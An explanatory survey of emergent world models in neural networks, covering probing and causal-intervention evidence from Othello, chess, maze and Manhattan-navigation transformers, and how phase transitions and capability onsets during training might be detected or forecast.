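# Phase transitions in emergent world models and how to detect their onset

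## What counts as a world model, and what counts as a sudden onset

In neural network research, a world model is an internal representation of the state or structure behind the data, which the network uses to produce its outputs. A network can form one without being explicitly trained to. In the standard example, *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on transcripts of the board game Othello, which listed only the squares where players put their discs. The model received no picture of the board and no rules. It still learned to predict legal moves, with an error rate of 0.01 percent, and the researchers could read the position of the discs from its internal activations. When they altered those activations to change the colour of one disc in the model's representation of the board, its predictions shifted toward moves that were legal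 on the altered board.

Some world models seem to form quickly, after long stretches of training in which the usual measurements barely change. A developer who could predict such a change would have time to run tests, or to stop training, before a dangerous ability appeared. Whether anyone can predict it depends a good deal on how one defines "world model" and "sudden", and researchers use both terms loosely.

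### Inside a training run

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. In each training step, the network makes predictions for a batch of examples, a formula computes the loss (a number for how wrong the predictions were), and an optimisation program adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the loss. A run can take thousands or millions of steps, and developers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, along the way. Anyone who later studies how a structure formed has only these checkpoints to work from.

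After training, a network's parameters stay fixed, but its activations, the intermediate values it computes on the way to its answer, vary with the input. The activations of one layer form a vector, a list of numbers that marks a point in a space with very many dimensions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes the common working hypothesis that particular directions in this space correspond to features of the input. For example, text about the Golden Gate Bridge would produce a vector that lies far along a "Golden Gate Bridge" direction. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, every token (a word, a piece of a word or, in Othello, a move) has its own residual stream, a running vector to which each layer adds its results. Because later layers don't erase earlier results, the residual stream is a convenient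 place to look for such directions.

Researchers usually look for a world model with a probe, a small classifier or regressor trained to read a chosen variable from a network's internal activations. For Othello, a researcher runs the network on many games and records the activations after each move along with the true state of some square. The researcher then fits the probe to some of these pairs and tests it on the rest. A linear probe computes only weighted sums of the activations. A nonlinear probe adds a layer or so of computation, which lets it find variables that are encoded nonlinearly. But it may also work out the variable itself instead of reading it from the network, so careful studies run the same probe on an untrained network for comparison. In the Othello model, linear probes got more than 20 percent of squares wrong, while nonlinear probes got under 2 percent wrong at the best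 layer. On an untrained copy, both kinds got at least 25 percent wrong.

A causal intervention is an edit to internal activations that tests whether the network uses the information a probe can read. The edit that changed the disc's colour was one example. Another common form, activation patching, runs the network on two inputs and copies a chosen activation from one run into the other. If the output moves toward that of the run the activation was copied from, the activation affects the output. Researchers can also push activations along a direction and observe how the output changes. When Anthropic did this with the Golden Gate Bridge direction in one of its models, at ten times the normal maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge when asked about its physical form.

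### Decoding, match and use

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, turn the informal idea into a definition, with a robot vacuum cleaner as their picture. The world *w* is the living room. A camera *α* turns the room into an image, the first part of the network, *f*₁, turns the image into activations, and the rest turns those activations into motor commands. The candidate world model is the robot's state on a simplified floor plan. Let *φ* be the function that assigns to each real situation its place on the plan, and let *g* be a probe. The network contains the world model if

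*φ*(*w*) = *g*(*f*₁(*α*(*w*)))

holds to a good approximation. In words, the probe reads from the activations the same position that an observer of the room would mark on the plan. Both *φ* and *g* have to come from classes of simple functions chosen beforehand. Without that restriction the definition is empty, since a sufficiently complicated *g* could manufacture the floor plan on its own.

The definition of a world model concerns the inside of the network, so good behaviour is not enough to meet it. A program could predict tic-tac-toe positions perfectly from a lookup table of move sequences, but it would be odd to say that the table models the game. The tests are whether a simple probe can decode the variable, whether the decoded structure matches the world beyond what is already evident in the raw data, and whether the network uses that structure. A network can pass any one of these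 tests and fail another.

Decoding is the easiest test to pass. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount that probing studies between 2016 and 2019 catalogued many kinds of information present in activations. They caution that researchers still need to consider what they can conclude from the presence of information alone.

Many impressive results weaken under the test of match. Li and colleagues call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function could read it straight off the input, and "emergent" only if none could read it off the output. (Their "emergent" has nothing to do with speed.) The condition on the input matters for geography, because counts of which words occur near which others already carry a rough linear picture of it. To measure how much, Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*,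 took nearly 40,000 place names that earlier researchers had used to argue that language models represent space, and replaced the model's activations with static word vectors, fixed lists of numbers that summarise which words each word appears near. Probes on these vectors accounted for 50 to 59 percent of the variance in the places' coordinates. Probes on the language model Llama-2 do considerably better, at around 90 percent. But where Barenholtz could examine the advantage, it lay mostly in putting places in the right country. Within countries, every representation he tried ordered places poorly, which a map ought to do better. His comparison does not address results from interventions or show that language models lack maps, but it does show that a high probe score for location is weak evidence of one.

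Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found that the information a probe can decode and the information a model uses can differ in both directions within a single network. They trained an image model to count black shapes on a grid. The model has a vector for each patch of the image and a summary vector on which it bases its answer. In the final layers, a linear probe could decode the total count from patches that contained a shape with over 90 percent accuracy, but replacing their vectors with the corresponding ones from an image with a different count did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse on the same patches, but the swap did change the answer. They tentatively suggest that by the final layers the model has already moved the count into the summary vector and no longer uses the copies in the patches. *Decodability is Not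 Causality* (2026) reports a similar gap for a model's true-or-false answers, where many of the features a probe relied on most reflected the behaviour without causing it.

A network can also use a representation to varying degrees. In a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, researchers at OpenAI found one neuron that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. Fixing its value made the generated text positive or negative, so the neuron passes the test, but it does not determine which character comes next. Li and colleagues count this as an incomplete causal world model. They suspect that general-purpose systems will have at most local ones, which operate on only some kinds of input.

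A network may pass the three tests at different training steps, so the question of when its world model appeared has no answer until someone specifies which test to use.

The phrase "world model" has an older, separate use in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. There, a world model is usually an explicit simulator that predicts what the environment will do after each possible action, so that the agent can plan. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, write in this tradition and want such a model to capture how entities interact with each other and with their surroundings. Designers build the simulator in, so they know where it is. The definition above concerns representations that nobody built in, and it requires only that they capture the current state of the world, not that they can simulate actions. A network that generates plausible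 next frames without any simple, readable internal state can be a world model in the reinforcement-learning sense without containing one under the definition above.

### What makes a change a phase transition

The terms for describing sudden change come from physics, and *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer et al., 2026) gives the standard ones. A phase is a regime of qualitatively stable behaviour, such as liquid or vapour. A control parameter is a quantity, such as temperature, that can move the system from one phase to another when it changes. An order parameter is a quantity, such as density, that distinguishes the phases.

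For neural networks, the control parameter may be the training step, the model size, the amount of data, or the context length (how much text the model takes in at once). A jump across model sizes appears when comparing networks from separate training runs, whereas a jump across steps happens within a single run, where a monitor could in principle catch it. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, advises against using the metric one wants to explain as the order parameter. A jump in test accuracy alone may come from the pass-or-fail scoring, but if a measure of the internal mechanism moves as well, there is a change in the network to explain.

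Strictly, a phase transition exists only in the limit of an infinitely large system, because the curves are smooth in a finite one. No training run meets that standard. In the looser working sense, a phase transition is a change in a network's structure or behaviour that is fast compared with the training before and after it.

One piece of the physics still bears on early warning. Suppose a system settles at whatever value of the order parameter *m* minimises

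*S*(*m*) = (*r*/2)*m*² + (*u*/4)*m*⁴, with *u* > 0,

and that the control parameter acts by changing *r*. While *r* is positive the only minimum lies at *m* = 0 and the structure is absent. Once *r* drops below zero the minimum moves to *m* = ±√(−*r*/*u*), which starts at zero and grows continuously. Just before that point the bottom of the valley flattens and *m* fluctuates more and more widely. Physicists call this a second-order transition, and the growing fluctuations are a warning. In a first-order transition a separate valley forms some distance away and deepens until it is the lower of the two. The preferred value then jumps, and since the old valley never had to flatten, *m* itself need not give any sign beforehand. A crossover is a rapid change that stays smooth even in the infinite limit.

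Lavie and colleagues worked out which kind occurs when a single attention layer, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, learns to copy the previous token. With standard attention, they found a first-order transition at roughly 300 training examples. With a simplified linear form, they found a second-order transition followed by a crossover. The first-order result is discouraging for early warning but does not rule it out. Their control parameter is the amount of data, and their theory identifies the solution that the data favour, whether or not an optimiser reaches it, rather than tracing one run step by step. Some other measurement might also change while the order parameter stays flat.

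The way a researcher plots or samples a run can also make a gradual change look sudden. This could happen even with a hypothetical score for some internal structure that rises by one point every 1,000 steps, from 0 at the start to 100 at step 100,000.

| Training step | Score | Distance along an ordinary axis | Distance along a logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.01% | 20% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.1% | 40% |
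| 1,000 | 1 | 1% | 60% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 10% | 80% |
| 50,000 | 50 | 50% | 94% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 100% | 100% |

On an ordinary axis this is a straight line. On a logarithmic axis, where each tenfold increase in steps takes up the same width, the score stays at or below 10 for the first four fifths of the plot and gains 90 points in the last fifth. Sparse checkpoints can also make gradual and sudden growth look the same. A developer who saved the network only at steps 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 would get scores of 1, 10 and 100, but a run in which the score jumped from 10 to 100 within 200 steps could produce the same three scores.

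*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) found that in Pythia, a family of openly released language models, the ability to copy repeated sequences went from almost nothing to strong between two neighbouring public checkpoints, at about 1.1 and 2.1 billion tokens of training text. These checkpoints are too far apart to show how steep the change was. Not every reported transition is produced by the choice of axis, though. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) looked for one on a linear axis to rule this out. It reported that several word statistics shifted together early in training while the loss curve showed no transition, but it studied only one model, with 3.6 million parameters.

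Since smooth curves have no natural starting point, onset here means the training step at which a stated measure of a structure or ability first crosses a threshold fixed in advance. The onset therefore depends on the threshold. In the invented run, raising the threshold from 10 to 90 moves the onset from step 10,000 to step 90,000.

### Hindsight, detection and forecast

Recognising a transition after the run is the easiest task that people call detection, because the researcher has the whole curve and can pick out the bend. Much of the work with the local learning coefficient, a measure of the geometry around the network's current parameters, detects transitions this way. Detection during the run is harder, because the curve stops at the present step and a real change may look like noise. Forecasting a transition has to be done before its onset.

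Howe argues that earlier research on warning signals never scored them as forecasts, and sets out what scoring would require. First, the event needs a fixed definition. Howe initially defined it as the point where a run reached half of its own maximum, but this definition failed when a freak late reading in one run shifted the maximum. It also can't be used during training, because the maximum isn't known yet. Howe replaced it with an absolute level that the measure must hold for two consecutive evaluations.

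Lead time is the number of training steps between an alarm and the onset it predicts. Reporting how well a signal ranks runs from early to late onset instead can be very misleading. In Howe's small language models, a rule based on the training loss ranked the runs exactly as well as a rule based on a precursor, a component that forms before the capability and is needed for it. But the loss rule, which Howe calls a "nowcast", gave a median of only 50 steps of notice, while the precursor rule gave 975.

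A false alarm is an alarm in a training run in which the capability never develops. Measuring the false-alarm rate therefore requires such runs, and ordinary practice produces few. Some candidates are doubtful because the capability would have developed with more training, which means the alarm was merely early. In others, the network has settled into a different structure. The clearest cases are runs in which the experimenter deliberately prevents the capability from developing, for instance by removing from the data the repetition that a copying ability depends on. Howe requires at least five negative runs on each side of every split between fitting and testing. This minimum is low, because even with no alarms in five such runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 45 percent at 95 percent confidence. With no alarms in ten, it could still be as high as 26 percent.

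Finally, a forecast should give an interval, not just a single time. Howe uses split-conformal prediction, which measures how far the forecasts missed on a set of calibration runs and sets the interval wide enough to have covered a stated share of those runs, say 90 percent. To test the interval, one then freezes the alarm threshold and the width, trains new networks, and counts how often the onset falls inside it.

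## Board positions inside Othello and chess models

Othello is a convenient test case because the list of moves determines the true board. Researchers can check a probe's prediction for every square and work out which moves would be legal on a board they have altered. The network from the Othello study, usually called Othello-GPT, is now a standard test model, and later work has corrected the first account of how it stores the board.

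### From move lists to an edited board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A legal move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour, and every trapped disc changes colour. One move can flip discs several squares away, and a disc can change colour many times in a game, so remembering who placed each disc is not enough to tell which moves are legal.

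Li and colleagues gave each of the 60 playable squares its own token, so a game is a sequence of up to 60 tokens. The tokens don't encode the board's geometry, such as C4 being next to B4. The main training set contained 20 million games of random legal moves, and a second set came from about 140,000 championship games. The network was a transformer with eight layers, eight attention heads per layer and vectors of 512 numbers.

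Before training, Othello-GPT's top choice of move was illegal 93.29 percent of the time. Training on random games reduced this to 0.01 percent, and training on championship games reduced it to 5.17 percent. To check for memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on games it had never seen was 0.02 percent. Checking only the top choice is a lenient measure, however. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves grows over the game, reaching 7.1 percent by move 58.

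The nonlinear probes' error in predicting the board state fell from 11.3 percent after the first layer to 1.7 percent after the seventh, then rose to 4.6 percent after the last. This suggests that the network computes the board state over several layers and retains it in a form that is harder to decode at the end, where it outputs a move.

To change a disc's colour in the network's representation, Li and colleagues ran the network on part of a game and stopped at the fourth layer. There they took the vector *x* for the latest move and nudged its numbers until the probe read one chosen disc as the opposite colour:

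*x*′ = *x* − *α* ∂*L*/∂*x*

Here *L* measures how far the probe's reading is from the altered board, and *α* sets the size of each nudge. The next layer partly restored the old colour because it also used the unedited vectors of earlier moves. The researchers therefore repeated the edit after every remaining layer.

If the altered board had *N* legal moves, these were compared with the network's top *N* predictions, and every missing or wrong move counted as an error. In 1,000 positions that can occur in legal play, the edits reduced the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12. In another 1,000 that legal play cannot reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is more impressive because no training game could have contained those boards.

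### Black and white, or mine and theirs

Linear probes did badly because they looked for each disc's color, while the network tracked whether the disc belonged to the player about to move. The poor results had seemed to mean that the network stored the board in some nonlinear form. Nanda found the simpler explanation, described in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, after noticing neurons that fired on every other move. One of them responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on odd moves, and to the reverse on even moves. The colors switched because the network plays both sides, so the player about to move alternates between black and white.

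A linear probe cannot correct for this, as the four possible cases show. Let *m* be +1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let *p* be +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is.

| Player to move (*p*) | Owner of the disc (*m*) | Colour of the disc |
|---|---|---|
| Black (+1) | Player to move (+1) | Black |
| Black (+1) | Opponent (−1) | White |
| White (−1) | Player to move (+1) | White |
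| White (−1) | Opponent (−1) | Black |

The colour is the product of *p* and *m*, but a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum, *am* + *bp* + *c*. This sum averages to *c* over both the two black cases and the two white cases, so no choice of weights can separate black from white. A nonlinear probe can compute the product, and Nanda suspects that the original nonlinear probes did so. The linear probes still got almost 80 percent of squares right, partly because telling empty squares from occupied ones doesn't require the product.

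A linear probe that Nanda trained only on odd moves was almost perfect on those moves, and it worked reasonably well on even moves once its output was reversed. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, had predicted an underlying linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, one of the original researchers, had thought the representation was truly nonlinear. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a fuller study by Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg reached more than 99 percent accuracy with linear mine/theirs probes from the end of the fourth layer onwards.

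Nanda also made the edits simpler, reversing the sign of one coordinate along the probe's direction for one square, and the predicted moves changed accordingly. Nanda showed this in a few examples, some of which needed adjustment by hand. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) later tested the approach more systematically, using networks trained on ordinary Othello and on variants with altered rules, such as one in which trapped discs vanish instead of flipping. Linear mine/theirs probes worked for every game. Adding a multiple of the probe's direction at all eight layers moved the predictions toward those expected for the altered board. In networks trained on two games, a probe fitted to one game could edit the other's board almost as well as the other game's own probe.

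The variable a developer tracks can determine when, or whether, they detect a board representation forming during training. At its best layer, Li and colleagues' linear black/white probe had an error of 26.7 percent on the untrained network and 20.4 percent on the trained one. A developer who followed this probe through training would have seen the error fall by about six points while a nearly complete board representation formed, and an alarm set at 10 percent error would never have gone off.

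A nonlinear probe avoids that failure, but its accuracy depends on how much training data it has. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, retrained both kinds of probe on the released Othello-GPT with about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than in the original study. The nonlinear black/white probe reached only 89 percent accuracy, against 98 percent originally, while the linear mine/theirs probe reached 98.6 percent from the same small sample. If 95 percent accuracy were the threshold for saying that the board representation had formed, the linear probe would meet it and the nonlinear probe would not, at the same checkpoint. Using the nonlinear probe during training could therefore date the onset late, or miss it.

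### How to read a probe score

Even with the right variable, a raw accuracy means little by itself. Garg proposes placing it between two reference points. The floor is the best score a predictor can reach from some simple description of the input, without any access to the network. The ceiling is the best score anyone could reach from the full input. The gap between them is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

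*U* = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

For Othello the ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. The floor depends on what the simple description is allowed to include, so Garg built three descriptions, each richer than the last. The richest records who placed a disc on each square and how long ago. This gives the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped, so any headroom above that floor can only come from working out the flips.

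| Information behind the floor | Floor, black/white | *U*, linear black/white probe | Floor, mine/theirs | *U*, linear mine/theirs probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and position of the square | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| The above, plus the most recent moves | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| The above, plus who placed each disc and when | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The mine/theirs probe scored 0.986, which covers (0.986 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81) of the gap between the highest floor and a perfect score. That is about 0.93 from these rounded figures; Garg reports 0.92. The network therefore represents linearly most of the information that flips add to the board. The black/white probe scored 0.745, below the score from disc placement alone. Compared with the lowest floor, it would have looked like modest evidence of a board.

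The figure of −0.30 exaggerates the shortfall, because Garg's floor came from a more flexible predictor than the linear probe it was compared with. When both were linear, the floor dropped to 0.762 and *U* rose to −0.07, but the conclusion stays the same. Adding the network's activations to a linear predictor that already had the disc placements lowered black/white accuracy by 0.001 and raised mine/theirs accuracy by 0.18.

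An alarm set on raw probe accuracy could go off for the wrong reason. Li and colleagues' probes got 73 to 75 percent of squares right on an untrained network, so a threshold of 70 percent would trigger before the first training step. A threshold of 78 percent on the mine/theirs probe would be little better, since a network could cross it by recording only who placed each disc, without tracking flips. If the developer wants an alarm when the network has recovered half of the headroom, the raw threshold should be 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.19, or about 0.905. This threshold depends on the 0.81 floor, and Garg notes that a description that approximated the flips would raise the floor and lower every *U*.

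The reference points also change with the data. In a separate experiment, Garg trained transformers to combine the results of several simulated scientific studies, then tested them on noisier ones. A probe's score for one hidden quantity (the share of variance it explained) fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe's share of the headroom was 78 percent before and 82 percent after, so the lower score doesn't show that the representation was damaged. A developer who alters the data partway through a run would need to recompute both reference points. Otherwise, the new data alone could set off the alarm or keep it from going off.

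Probe accuracy also depends on the choice of test inputs. Chawla and colleagues trained one network on both ordinary Othello and a variant with vanishing discs. Long move sequences that are legal in both games almost always come from ordinary Othello. A probe for the variant's board did well on typical games of the variant, but on these shared sequences it was only about 67 percent accurate at the fifth layer. The network could represent the variant's board but mostly did not when ordinary Othello was far more likely.

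### What is known about when the board forms

None of the Othello studies discussed here plots probe accuracy against training step. Li and colleagues modelled one of their plots on an earlier study of the chess program AlphaZero, which had tracked what probes could read over the course of training, but they replaced the training axis with probe size. They also examined when the board becomes readable during a game, rather than during training, and found that a square was easiest to read once it had been in its current state for some moves, though not for too long.

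Other comparisons also use fully trained networks. Singh and colleagues cite work by Hazineh and colleagues, who found a linear representation of the board even in a transformer with one layer and one attention head, and a stronger one in deeper networks. These results show how the representation varies with model size, but not whether each network acquired it gradually or all at once.

Chawla and colleagues released their trained networks and checkpoints, but checkpoints saved at the end of each epoch (one pass through the training data) would probably be too far apart to show when the board representation emerges. With 20 million games and batches of 4,096, one of their epochs lasts about 4,900 training steps. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained a smaller Othello network for 5,000 steps and could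 read much of the board from it by the end. The two set-ups differ in learning rate, batch size and network size, so their steps do not correspond exactly, but most of the board representation might still form before the first epoch ends.

The Othello experiments therefore show that the network represents the board and uses that representation, but not that the representation forms suddenly. That remains to be tested, and the test would probably take little compute by current standards. A researcher could save a checkpoint every 50 steps of a 5,000-step run, then fit a mine/theirs probe at each of the 100 checkpoints, subtract the baseline and repeat the activation edits. The edits would matter as much as the probe because the board might be readable from the network's activations for some time before later layers learn to use it.

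### Why a network tracks discs it does not need yet

Rofin and colleagues asked what in the training signal leads Othello-GPT to represent the board. Many discs don't affect which moves are legal next. A network that only has to predict the next move could ignore those discs, yet Othello-GPT represents them too.

Their explanation traces three ways that the gradient, which determines how the optimiser changes each parameter, can influence the activations at a given move. In direct learning, the activations help predict the next move. In pre-caching, they help predict a later move, because attention lets later positions use them. In circuit sharing, they need not help with any prediction. The network applies the same parameters at every position, so a computation it learns because it helps at one move also runs at the others.

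Myopic training, a method that Rofin and colleagues took from earlier work, removes the second route by blocking the gradient from the loss at one position to the activations at earlier positions. The network can still use information from earlier moves, but it isn't trained to prepare information there for later predictions. With myopic training, the Othello network's board representation was much weaker.

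That is good evidence that the network learns to represent the board partly because doing so helps with later moves, but it comes from one training run of each kind. The myopic network also trained less stably and never predicted moves as well as the normal one, so its board representation might be weaker partly because it learned less overall.

A second experiment avoids this problem by leaving the training unchanged. The researchers trained a normal network, fitted linear probes to it, and then repeated the run exactly, measuring at each step how far each route pushed the activations toward their final form. They counted a disc as useful if flipping it would change the set of legal next moves. For useful discs, direct learning clearly contributed (a 95 percent interval of 2.85 to 12.38, in arbitrary units). For other discs, its contribution was indistinguishable from zero (−4.69 to 2.74),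 but pre-caching (0.55 to 3.05) and circuit sharing (2.93 to 9.91) both contributed. As expected under this account, the probes decoded useful discs better at every layer.

Circuit sharing seems to contribute more than pre-caching here, and myopic training doesn't remove circuit sharing, so the damage from myopic training may look surprisingly large. But pre-caching may matter more than its measured share suggests, because some computations need two attention layers, and the first prepares information that only the second uses, at a later position. In a toy task of this kind, normal networks were right at least 99 percent of the time, compared with about 76 percent for myopic ones.

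This is a reason to doubt that the board representation has a single onset. Discs that matter for the next move receive a training signal that the others lack, so they might become readable earlier, and an average over all 64 squares would hide the difference. Rofin and colleagues' method could test this because it produces a value for every training step, but for Othello they published only totals over the run. They did plot the value over training for one feature, a token's position in the original story, in a small language model trained on children's stories. Pre-caching began to influence that feature partway through training.

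### A bag of heuristics?

Some researchers doubt that "world model" is the right name for what Othello-GPT has. In 2024 Lin and colleagues argued that the network had learned a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules rather than one general procedure for flipping discs. Singh and colleagues cite an example from that work, in which one neuron in an early layer helps to mark B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the player who moved if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied. This is often right, but the move at A4 might have been legal because of a line in another direction, and then those discs should not change.

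Singh and colleagues then looked for such rules automatically by trying to predict each neuron's activity with a decision tree, a chain of at most four yes-or-no questions about the board. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, the tree explained more than 70 percent of the variance. The network still predicted legal moves well when they replaced such neurons with their trees, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed the neurons.

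They also switched off only the neurons for one specific pattern, such as a diagonal that makes a certain square legal. On the 48 squares outside the middle of the board, this cut the square's probability to below 1 percent of its original value in 7.7 percent of the positions with that pattern, compared with 0.76 percent of positions where a different pattern made the square legal. The rules therefore affect behaviour, but the network still predicted the move in most cases, so other mechanisms must contribute.

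The intervention studies indicate that the network's later layers use the board representation, however the network computes it. Changing one disc in the representation changes the predicted moves in the way the rules of Othello require, even on boards that no legal game can reach. There would be no reason to expect this from a collection of rules that mapped remembered move sequences directly to predictions. The two findings are compatible because earlier layers can assemble the board with many local rules, and layers 5 and 6 can apply further local rules to the assembled board to find legal moves. The definition of a world model does not require the network to compute the state elegantly.

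The objection is stronger as a prediction about reliability, since a set of local rules can have gaps, while a general flipping procedure would work in any position. Cao and colleagues describe a test that Vafa and colleagues ran on the Othello-GPT trained on championship games. The network treated the same board differently depending on the moves that led to it, and it mostly produced invalid games when the testers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones. The network trained on random games did not have these faults.

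If the network computes the board using hundreds of separate rules, it might learn them one by one. Overall accuracy would then rise smoothly even if the network learned each rule abruptly. Only measurements of individual squares or rules could show these abrupt onsets.

### Chess

The evidence for world models is weaker in chess, which has more kinds of pieces and more complicated moves than Othello. Karvonen (2024) trained language models on chess transcripts and used probes to argue that they had formed a world model of the game, much as Othello-GPT had. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, tested such claims more strictly. They trained 24 chess models, each with 86 million parameters, on six sets of games and with four training objectives. An adversary then played legal moves against each model, always choosing the one that made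 an illegal reply most likely.

All 24 models failed at least sometimes. In ordinary tests, those trained on the largest datasets made legal moves 99.75 to 99.98 percent of the time. Yet the adversary forced an illegal move in 97 percent of games against a model trained on 10 million random games. Against a model trained on 16 million human games, it succeeded in about 39 percent of games, or 86 percent when each game began with 60 random legal moves. This model's apparent command of the rules therefore depended partly on how closely the game resembled human play.

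Balogh and Jelasity also questioned whether the models used the board that probes could read. They examined illegal moves provoked by an adversary that tried to confuse the board probe, in models trained on the three largest sets with the ordinary next-token objective. More than 80 percent of these moves were also illegal on the board the probe read, so the models played them even though information readable by the probe ruled them out. Training a model to report the board as well as predict moves did little to prevent illegal moves.

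These results are weaker evidence against the Othello findings than they might seem. Balogh and Jelasity read the board only from the last layer, whereas the successful Othello edits began in the middle of the network. In the image model that counted shapes, the count was still readable in the final layers but no longer affected the answer there. A chess model could likewise use its board in the middle layers and leave an unused copy at the end. Balogh and Jelasity did not edit the middle layers, so their experiments cannot show whether this happens. Even so, a developer who monitored only the last layer could be tracking a copy of the board that has little effect on the model's moves.

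## Maps inside maze-solving and navigation models

The Othello and chess studies examined fully trained networks. Two groups studying mazes and street maps have also probed checkpoints from earlier in training. One found that an internal map improved at the same time as performance, while the other found that different parts of a network's ability to navigate matured thousands of training steps apart.

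### Mazes written as lists of connections

Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, trained small transformers on mazes written as text. Each cell of the grid has its own token. The text lists every pair of connected cells in random order, so connections that are close together in the maze can be far apart in the text. It then gives the start, the target and the shortest path between them. The network has to learn to produce this path.

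They concentrated on two networks. "Jirpy" has 9.6 million parameters and was trained on mazes with forks. "Hallway" has 1.2 million and was trained on mazes without forks, where it mostly had to follow a corridor. On new 6-by-6 mazes with forks, jirpy reached the target 99.2 percent of the time but avoided walking through walls only 84.0 percent of the time.

The researchers looked for a map in the vector of a single token, the marker just before the path. They fitted a separate linear probe for each side of each cell to predict whether there was a wall. Jirpy's probes worked best at the second layer, where they were over 90 percent accurate and could reconstruct most of a maze from that one vector. Some of this accuracy is automatic because the outer walls never change. In a 6-by-6 maze with exactly one route between any two cells, 24 of the 144 cell sides are on the boundary and 70 of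 the rest are open. Always guessing "wall" on the boundary and "open" elsewhere would be right 65 percent of the time. The weaker networks in their wider sweep, whose probes never exceeded 80 percent, may therefore have had much less of a map than that figure suggests.

The researchers then repeated the probing at checkpoints of both networks. Hallway never formed a clear map, but Jirpy did, and its map improved most during the periods when its performance rose most sharply. They compare this to grokking, and *Linearly Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, a workshop abstract, describes the rise in generalisation as sharp. But the evidence comes from one run. The researchers do not say at which training step either change began or how long it took, and they do not report that the map became readable first. If the two changes happen together, probing for the map gives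 no earlier warning than testing maze-solving. Closely spaced checkpoints from several runs might show whether one comes first.

Hallway could serve as a negative run for measuring false alarms. *Structured Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, a poster by Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues on the same work, attributes hallway's missing map to its easier task. That may be right, but hallway was also much smaller than jirpy, and it learned to predict the whole text, whereas jirpy learned to predict only the path. The sweep raises a different problem for an alarm, because some networks solved mazes well without a linear map that the probes could find, although the very best networks had one.

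Ivanitskiy and colleagues could not show that the network used its map. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) showed that two better networks, nicknamed Stan and Terry, did use their maps. The paper used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. Terry represented each connection in the maze with one feature. Stan used two, one specific to that connection and one active for all connections. This may explain why earlier edits along a single probe direction had failed.

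When the researchers switched on the feature for a connection that the maze lacked, the network often planned a path through that connection. In Stan this worked 35 percent of the time. Switching features off worked less well, and the test was impossible in Stan because it required longer mazes, which the network already failed to solve. Stan and Terry both solved about 95 percent of mazes, so similar performance does not mean that two networks store the map in the same form. A monitor built for one might miss part of the map in the other.

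### The Manhattan taxi dispute

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route listed its origin and destination, then moves such as "N" or "SW". One training set contained shortest routes, another shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and a third random walks. All the transformers chose a legal next move almost every time, and linear probes recovered the current intersection with at least 91 percent accuracy.

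The researchers argued that choosing legal moves is weak evidence of a map. They imagined a version of Connect 4 with 1,000 rows, in which players may drop a disc into any column that isn't full. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random would make legal moves in over 99 percent of positions. Longer continuations are a better test. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, exactly the same continuations should be possible after both. The random-walk network passed this "compression" test only half the time, and the shortest-path network 10 percent of the time.

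They also tried to reconstruct the map implied by the random-walk network's routes, but it contained streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over others. When they instead added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the reconstructed map looked much more like Manhattan, so random errors alone did not seem to explain the result. They concluded that the network's map was incoherent.

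Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the same random-walk network and found an accurate map. For each intersection *v*, they averaged the activation vectors from rides passing through it and subtracted the average over all intersections:

*u*ᵥ = *c*ᵥ − *c̄*

The resulting direction *u*ᵥ serves as the network's feature for that intersection. At layer 18, these directions could identify 99.6 percent of intersections with at least 90 percent accuracy on new rides. The network also encoded how the streets connect. Given a state and a legal move, probes identified the correct next intersection 89.2 percent of the time, even for starting points not used to fit them.

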